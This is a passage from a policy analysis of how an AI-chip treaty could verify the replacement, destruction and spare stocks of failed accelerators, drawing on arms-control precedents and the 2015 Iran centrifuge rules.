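3. While they watched, the owner burned or blew up any remaining solid fuel. It then crushed, flattened, cut in two or blew up the main parts of the missile.
4. The head of the inspection team and an escort from the host country confirmed the results in a written report.
5. The missile stopped counting toward the treaty's limits only after all this.

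Most of this would work for accelerators, except for letting the owner remove electronics in advance. That made sense in a missile treaty but would defeat the purpose of a treaty about chips. The operator should remove nothing until the inspector has identified the accelerator. The operator could then take off the heat sink, which covers the processor and memory, so that the inspector could check that every memory stack was there.

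Each accelerator should stay in the inspector's sight from the time it leaves its sealed box until it is shredded. Weighing the accelerators beforehand and the fragments afterward would help show that nothing had been removed whole. But watching matters more, because weighing wouldn't reveal a missing memory stack, which weighs only a fraction of a gram.

START I also required owners to leave the remains of a dismantled bomber in view of satellites for 90 days, unless inspectors examined them sooner. Keeping the fragments of accelerators in a sealed bin for a similar period would give the other side time to ask for a second look. The treaty required some of the cuts to a bomber to be at places that were obviously not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. This rule is worth copying for accelerators, by cutting through the silicon rather than unplugging parts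 from the board.

If a failed accelerator was unobserved for a while before it reached the shredder, the destruction certificate should record that its identity was unconfirmed, and the registered accelerator should remain listed as unaccounted for.

### Could the verifier just wait until chips are obsolete?

Baker's list of ways to cheat includes falsely reporting that an "elimination facility" has melted a state's chips, and then diverting them. He proposes "elimination inspections", in which inspectors attend specified procedures, supplemented by unattended surveillance equipment. Alternatively, he suggests requiring a storage period before elimination, long enough for the chips to become unusable or obsolete. He includes this storage period in a combination of measures that he thinks could detect at least 90 percent of attempted violations.

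Baker doesn't say how long the storage period should be. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, but a company often retires a chip because a newer one does the same work more cheaply. A state trying to break a treaty may have no access to newer chips and may not mind the extra cost.

The table tests the idea on three generations of Nvidia accelerators. The figures are based on Nvidia's published peak speeds for the number formats commonly used to train on each generation, and on the MIRI draft's assumption that accelerators run at half their peak speed.

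| Accelerator | Launched | Time for 1,000 to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 6 months |
| A100 | 2020 | 2.5 months |
| H100 | 2022 | 12 days |

Even nine-year-old accelerators could exceed the draft's main limit within a year, although they might not reach half of peak speed in practice. The A100s would use about $70,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. That is about three and a half times what the H100s would use, but it would hardly deter a government.

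An evader could also add old, unregistered chips to newer, registered ones and push a training run over a limit without the regulator noticing. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), recent methods make it practical to train a model on a mixture of hardware.

A waiting period would therefore have to last a decade or more under limits as low as those in the MIRI draft. The treaty might lengthen it further by slowing the production of new chips, since old chips stay competitive longer when there are fewer replacements. If the reference cluster kept replacing accelerators at the same rate, it would accumulate 30,000 to 90,000 failed ones in ten years. Waiting makes more sense with a higher limit. A thousand A100s would need 20 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a treaty that allowed training up to that level could treat small numbers of them as harmless.

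### Drives and other parts that hold data

Operators often destroy failed drives themselves because the drives may contain customer data or the weights of a valuable model. Article V(7) doesn't stop them, since drives aren't AI chips. The operator of the reference cluster could be destroying drives every day. Drives caused 4.4 percent of the interruptions in Meta's recent job, which would be one to four interruptions a day at 100,000 accelerators.

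The verifier has some reason to care about these drives. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would require owners to save records of their training runs for inspectors to check, and an operator could destroy the evidence of a banned run by reporting that the drive holding it had failed. A good solution would be to keep the required records on at least two drives in different servers. Before the operator destroyed one drive, an inspector would note its serial number and confirm that the other copy still matched the signed hash.

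Inspectors wouldn't need to read the drive or take it away. The MIRI draft prohibits them from removing storage devices or data from a training facility, which should reassure operators. Destroying drives on site also means that no drives leave the building, which is useful because a memory stack is small enough to hide inside a drive's case.

Other parts need different treatment:

- **Accelerators.** HBM loses its contents without power, so secrecy is rarely a good reason to destroy an accelerator before inspectors have seen it. Its secret keys may survive, and the operator could ask for their erasure once the inspector has used them to identify it.
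- **Ordinary memory modules.** These also lose their data without power and can go back to the vendor in the usual way.
- **Trusted Platform Modules.** Nvidia lets customers replace these themselves, so an inspector should link the new module to the server before the operator destroys the old one.
- **Network cards.** An operator that destroys one for secrecy may have to pay for the replacement. If the card contains the verifier's monitoring equipment, both sides should examine it before anyone destroys it.

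## How many spares are needed, and how much would supervision slow training?

The reference cluster would probably lose less than 1 percent of its computing power to supervised repairs, as long as inspectors are on site every day and replacement accelerators are already in the building. Otherwise the loss could rise to several percent. These are estimates, since nobody has run a cluster under this kind of supervision.

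Supervision need not slow training much, because training can continue while a broken server is repaired. Software moves the job to other servers within minutes of a failure. Technicians then take hours or weeks to repair the broken server, and inspectors only need to supervise that repair.

### Restarting the job

After a failure in ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs restart together from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues broke down how long this takes at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement GPU can take five minutes if the job has to request new machines, but much less if a few GPUs are on standby. Setting up the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

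The whole recovery takes up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, that can leave only 8 minutes, or 44 percent of the time, for training.

Meta's newer method divides the GPUs into groups called replicas, each holding a complete copy of the model. Its test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, in four buildings. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart, and the other 11 soon resume training. The restarted replica copies the current model from a healthy replica while the others work through their next step. At the end of that step, it applies the same update as the others without contributing to it, so all 12 copies match again.

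The whole job still stalls for about 3 minutes per failure. For the other 7 minutes of the recovery it runs on 11 of its 12 replicas, which gives:

effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12. That would give 68 percent, so it looks like a misprint.

The 80 percent figure is a calculation based on one short test, and it may be optimistic. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined, nearly five minutes in total. The calculation's three-minute total seems to assume two later fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. With the measured stalls, effective training time would be about 72 percent. But failures may be less frequent than Meta assumes. At one failure every 50 minutes, the low estimate for the reference cluster, effective training time would be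 80 percent with the old method and 93 percent with the new one.

Other methods don't use a standby server when the original hardware still works. Kim and colleagues keep the model's state in memory on the same server, along with a second copy of the training program that is ready to take over. They estimate from a simulation that this would keep a job on 131,072 GPUs productive more than 95 percent of the time, even if this type of failure happened every 10 minutes. Their largest real test used 72 GPUs.

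Restarts can't wait for an inspector's approval. With failures every 18 minutes, a five-minute wait at each restart would cut the old method's effective training time from 44 to 17 percent. An inspector would also have little to check, because no hardware moves. The standby servers are already in the building, registered and sealed, and the software only changes which servers are in use. The operator should declare the standbys in advance so that the verifier can set its network monitors to account for their traffic.

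### What does a day of waiting cost?

Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the average number of servers out of use because of supervision:

servers waiting = repairs per day × days each one waits

The reference cluster would have at most about 22 to 62 hands-on repairs a day. If supervision added one day to each repair, 22 to 62 more of the 12,500 servers (0.2 to 0.5 percent) would be idle at any time. Adding a week would idle 154 to 434 more servers (1.2 to 3.5 percent), and adding two weeks would idle 308 to 868 more (2.5 to 6.9 percent).

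An ordinary cluster of this size might already have about 480 servers out of service, so one extra day would increase that number by 5 to 13 percent. An operator would notice the change but could plan for it.

The wait for an inspector can also overlap with the hours of testing that come before a hands-on repair. If the operator notified the inspectors when testing began, an inspector could be free by the time it ended. Repeated repairs are a bigger problem, because a server that needs three attempts could wait for an inspector three times.

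Better diagnosis would therefore save time for inspectors as well as the operator. Wen and colleagues measured an 18 percent cut in repair time on H100 machines. If servers are normally out for one to three weeks, a cut of that size would save roughly one to four days per repair, which is more than a well-run inspection should add. An operator that already has good diagnostic software would gain less.

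These averages assume that the operator has enough standby servers. Running out would slow training much more under Meta's method, because a replica that can't replace a failed server stays out of the job, which removes a twelfth of the computing power. The number of servers waiting also varies by chance. To have enough standbys on nearly all days, an operator facing a one-day delay would need 36 to 86 additional ones instead of 22 to 62.

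### How many inspectors?

There seem to be no public figures for how long a supervised repair would take, so the staffing estimate uses assumed times. Suppose that replacing an accelerator takes two hours of an inspector's time, including the identity checks, resealing and records. Suppose that other hands-on repairs, such as replacing a cable, take half an hour because cameras do most of the watching. The reference cluster would have 8 to 25 accelerator replacements and 14 to 37 other repairs a day:

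low estimate: 8 × 2 + 14 × 0.5 = 23 inspector-hours a day

high estimate: 25 × 2 + 37 × 0.5 ≈ 69 inspector-hours a day

If each inspector did six hours of this work in a shift, 4 to 12 would need to be on duty every day. Allowing for weekends, holidays and leave, this would require a staff of about 6 to 19. Keeping at least two inspectors on site around the clock would take about ten people even if there were few repairs.

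Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The reference cluster would need many more. Ten such clusters would need about 60 to 190 inspectors, so a treaty covering every large data center would need many hundreds. If inspectors attended only the accelerator replacements and relied on cameras and electronic seals for everything else, their work would fall by about 30 percent.

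The verifier could also save up repairs and supervise them in batches. A repair would then wait, on average, half the time between sessions. The table values the idle accelerators at about $31,000 each and assumes that every repair works the first time.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Servers waiting | Share of the cluster | Value of idle accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site around the clock | 1 hour (assumed) | 1 to 3 | About 0.01% to 0.02% | $0.2 million to $0.6 million |
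| One session a day | 12 hours | 11 to 31 | 0.1% to 0.25% | $3 million to $8 million |
| One visit a week | 3.5 days | 77 to 217 | 0.6% to 1.7% | $19 million to $54 million |

Weekly visits look like a poor choice for a large cluster. They take as many hours of inspection as daily ones, because the number of repairs doesn't change, and they leave much more hardware idle. A server that needed a second repair attempt would also wait another week. One long session a day seems about right, with someone on call at night for urgent problems.

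A small site with 1,000 accelerators would have only two to four hands-on repairs a week, so resident inspectors would have very little to do. Weekly visits would idle the same share of the hardware as in a large cluster, but that would be only 6 to 17 accelerators, worth at most about half a million dollars. One team could travel between several such sites.

### How many spares?

The operator needs enough spare accelerators to last until the next delivery, plus some extra in case more fail than usual. If failures are independent, the number in a given period typically differs from the average by about the square root of the average. With *r* removals a day and *T* days between deliveries, a cautious stock is:

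spares = *r* × *T* + 3 × √(*r* × *T*)

The second term is three standard deviations, which leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of running out before each delivery. With a delivery every 14 days, average demand is 112 to 350 accelerators, and the formula gives a stock of 144 to 406.

| Days between deliveries | Spares needed | Share of the cluster | Multiple of the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold |
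|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 to 71 | 0.03% to 0.07% | 2 to 4 |
| 7 | 78 to 215 | 0.08% to 0.2% | 5 to 13 |
| 14 | 144 to 406 | 0.1% to 0.4% | 9 to 25 |
| 30 | 286 to 832 | 0.3% to 0.8% | 18 to 52 |

Even a month's supply of spares is less than 1 percent of the cluster, so their cost is unlikely to be a serious objection. The security risk is a bigger concern, because spares almost certainly work and so are more attractive to steal than failed accelerators. Every stock in the table exceeds the draft's threshold, so the spares would have to be kept in a declared facility, on the register and under seal.

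The operator could reduce this risk by keeping part of the reserve as working standby servers. Unlike boxed spares, these can attest every day and do useful work until they are needed. With 125 extra servers, or 1 percent of the cluster, the operator could leave broken servers sealed for two to six days before it ran short. But someone would eventually have to replace the failed accelerators, so the operator would still need some loose spares.

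More frequent deliveries would also reduce the number of spares kept on site. If the operator ordered one replacement after each failure, and each took 14 days to arrive, it would still need 144 to 406 spares in total, but most would be in transit and only about 30 to 60 would be on the shelf on an average day. This would shift some of the risk from the storeroom to the deliveries, so it would be an improvement only if the verifier could track the shipments well.

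A cluster would need more spares if many failures came close together. If a bad batch doubled the failure rate for two weeks, the high estimate would rise from about 406 spares to 779. At the doubled rate, 406 would last eight days. A single accident could be worse, since a cooling failure that ruined 100 servers would destroy 800 accelerators at once. It would be wasteful, and somewhat dangerous, for every cluster to store enough spares for that. A regional reserve makes more sense for rare disasters because ten clusters are unlikely to have one in the same week. Sharing the ordinary stock among ten clusters would reduce the number of spares much less, by about 9 to 15 percent, because most of that stock covers average demand.

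Rack-scale machines would need more spares if technicians replaced whole trays of four accelerators and sent them back to the vendor. Two weeks' supply would then be 144 to 406 trays, holding about 580 to 1,600 accelerators. Repairing the trays on site would avoid most of this increase.

The removal rate is uncertain by a factor of three, so the operator should probably start near the high end. After six months or a year, the two sides could recalculate the limit from the failures inspectors had confirmed.

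### Can the 14-day rule work?

If the operator had no spares, the MIRI draft's 14-day notice period for transfers would leave 112 to 350 servers, or 0.9 to 2.8 percent of the cluster, waiting for a new accelerator at any time. Because the whole server is idle while it waits, 900 to 2,800 accelerators would be out of use.

A stock of spares solves most of this problem. The operator can't predict which accelerators will fail, but it could schedule a delivery every two weeks, give notice 14 days ahead, and use the spares as failures occurred. If the vendor could otherwise deliver within two days, the notice rule would force the operator to hold about 120 to 340 more spares. These would be worth $4 million to $10 million, or at most about 0.3 percent of the value of the cluster's accelerators.

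Paperwork would still be a problem if every accelerator needed its own approval. One new accelerator would arrive for each failed one that left, so the reference cluster would generate 16 to 50 transfers a day, or roughly 6,000 to 18,000 a year. A standing approval would be much more practical. It could work like this:

- The verifier approves, for a year at a time, the models, suppliers, carriers and route, and the largest number of accelerators in one delivery.
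- The operator gives a day or two's notice of each delivery with the serial numbers, and inspectors may watch it arrive.
- The accelerators go straight into the sealed store, and the operator adds them to the register that day.
- Deliveries stop automatically if the number of spares used doesn't match the number of failed accelerators handed in.

The draft by Scher and colleagues could allow something like this, because the Executive Council can delegate specific powers to the Technical Body. But the United States or China could use its veto to block replacements for the other's clusters, which would then shrink by 3 to 9 percent a year. To prevent this, the treaty could allow a veto only when a standing approval comes up for renewal, not against individual deliveries.

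Under the draft's emergency exception, the verifier checks transfers only after they happen. That would suit a fire or flood, when a cluster might need hundreds of accelerators at once, but not routine deliveries.

### The closest precedent: Iran's centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers included rules for replacing centrifuges that break down. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactor fuel or, at much higher enrichment, for weapons. The rules are in *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

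For ten years, Iran could keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, enriching uranium at its Natanz plant. It had to move its surplus machines into a hall at the same site, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Replacement worked as follows:

1. The IAEA confirmed that a centrifuge had failed or suffered damage before Iran removed it.
2. Iran took a surplus centrifuge of the same type from storage and installed it, one for one.
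3. If the stock of surplus IR-1s fell to 500 or below, Iran could make new ones, but no faster than the average monthly "crash rate" and never enough to take the stock above 500.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, inspectors could visit the relevant buildings daily if they asked to. For 20 years, Iran also had to report its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, which are key centrifuge parts, and let the IAEA count and number them. The limit on the centrifuges themselves lasted half as long. The parts rule is a useful model for high-bandwidth memory, since a limit on finished accelerators is less effective if a state can secretly build more from loose parts.

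Iran's inspections are also a useful comparison for staffing. Iran agreed to raise the number of IAEA inspectors it would admit, known as designated inspectors, to between 130 and 150. They would not all have been in the country at once, and they covered much more than centrifuge repairs.

These rules show that rival governments can agree on a detailed procedure for replacing failed equipment, but they are weaker evidence that such a procedure works under pressure. The United States left the deal in 2018, about two years after it took effect, and Iran later exceeded the limits. Iran also started with so many surplus centrifuges that it had little need to make more. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* puts the surplus at Natanz at about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of a more advanced type, so there were about two spare IR-1s for each one in use.

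A chip treaty shouldn't copy those proportions. Even the 500-machine reserve was about 10 percent of the working centrifuges, and 10 percent of the reference cluster would be 10,000 accelerators, enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit in just over a day. The analogy is also weak in other ways:

- **Confirming a failure.** A crashed centrifuge is usually a wreck, while a faulty accelerator may fail only occasionally. Waiting for the verifier to confirm each fault before removal could take days. It would be better to confirm the accelerator's identity before removal and test it afterward.
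- **Size and location.** An IR-1 is nearly two meters tall, and all the machines under this limit were at one site. Accelerators are small and would be spread over many sites.
- **Supply.** Iran made its own centrifuges and kept its spares. Most operators buy accelerators from a foreign company that may want the failed ones back.
- **A second check.** The deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, so hidden centrifuges would have had to produce uranium that Iran also had to hide. Hidden accelerators leave no comparable material to find, so the count of accelerators matters more.

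Tying production to the failure rate also gives the operator a reason to exaggerate its failures. The Iran deal countered this by having the IAEA confirm each failure and by limiting the stock of spares. Another problem is that an average adjusts slowly when failures rise. Suppose a treaty allowed deliveries equal to the average failure rate over the past six months, and failures doubled from 25 to 50 a day. After a month, the allowance would have risen to only about 29 a day, and a full store of 400 spares would have run out within two to three weeks.

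One-for-one exchange handles this better. The operator would get a new accelerator for every failed one it handed in for testing, however many failed that month. It would gain nothing by exaggerating failures, provided that any returned accelerator that still worked went back into the store and counted as a spare. A limit on the total stock would still be useful in case the tests missed something. Failed accelerators awaiting destruction would need a separate limit, because if they counted toward the same one as working accelerators, slow destruction could block new deliveries.

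### What do limits on chip production allow?

The MIRI draft's cap on yearly chip production has to cover replacements as well as growth, but replacing failed chips would use a fairly small part of it. If accelerators last four or five years, the reference cluster would retire 20,000 to 25,000 a year because of age, compared with 3,000 to 9,000 that fail. If vendors could repair half of the failed accelerators, failures would require only 1,500 to 4,500 new ones a year.

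If demand for chips exceeded the total limit, vendors might sell to the highest bidders, and an operator with failed accelerators could be left without replacements. The treaty could reserve part of each year's production for replacements and release those chips only in exchange for failed accelerators or destruction certificates.

The draft also stops production at any factory that the verifier can't monitor. If that cut off a cluster's only supplier and its spares ran out, the cluster would lose 11 to 31 percent of its accelerators over four years. The operator could then retire some servers and use their working accelerators as spares for the rest. Each retired server would supply up to eight spares, so the operator would have to retire one to three servers a day to cover all the failures. This would keep new chips out of the facility, but inspectors would have more servers to open.

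### When the replacement is faster

One-for-one exchange works best when the replacement is the same model, but chip companies stop making old models after a few years. According to Nvidia's published figures, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at the same number format. If the reference cluster replaced each failed H100 with a B200, its capacity would grow by about 4 to 12 percent a year with no change in the number of accelerators.

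The Iran deal handled this in two ways. While the limit of 5,060 centrifuges was in force, Iran could replace a failed IR-1 only with another IR-1. For later years, when Iran could install better machines, the parties planned to count capacity instead of machines. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) describes how they would measure each type's output in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of how much enrichment a machine does. They would then use the measured output per centrifuge to calculate Iran's installed capacity in years 11 to 13.

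The MIRI draft already has a similar unit, the H100-equivalent, which is 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. If chips were exchanged by speed or memory, whichever ratio was higher, ten failed H100s would entitle the operator to four B200s, since a B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as an H100. But a B200 doesn't fit in a server built for H100s, so the operator would have to wait until 20 H100s had failed to exchange them for a new server with eight B200s.

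The centrifuge procedure measured machines while they worked together in a cascade, the linked group that enriches uranium. This is worth copying because an accelerator's peak speed doesn't reliably predict how fast thousands of them will train an AI model. The two sides could agree on a test job and run it on each new type of accelerator before setting its exchange rate.

Software can also increase a cluster's output. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes, Meta's new recovery method would get about 80 percent more training out of the same GPUs. A verifier that counts the calculations in each training run would record the increase, but one that only enforces limits on the number or rated speed of the chips would miss it.

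A treaty could also schedule upgrades in advance, as the Iran nuclear deal did. From the end of year 8, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors. It could make complete ones only after year 10, and it had to store them under IAEA monitoring until it needed them. For chips, a treaty could set a date after which a newer model may replace the H100 at a fixed exchange rate. The MIRI draft would also restrict the design of faster chips. If that worked, exchange rates would need few changes once operators had moved to the newest existing models.
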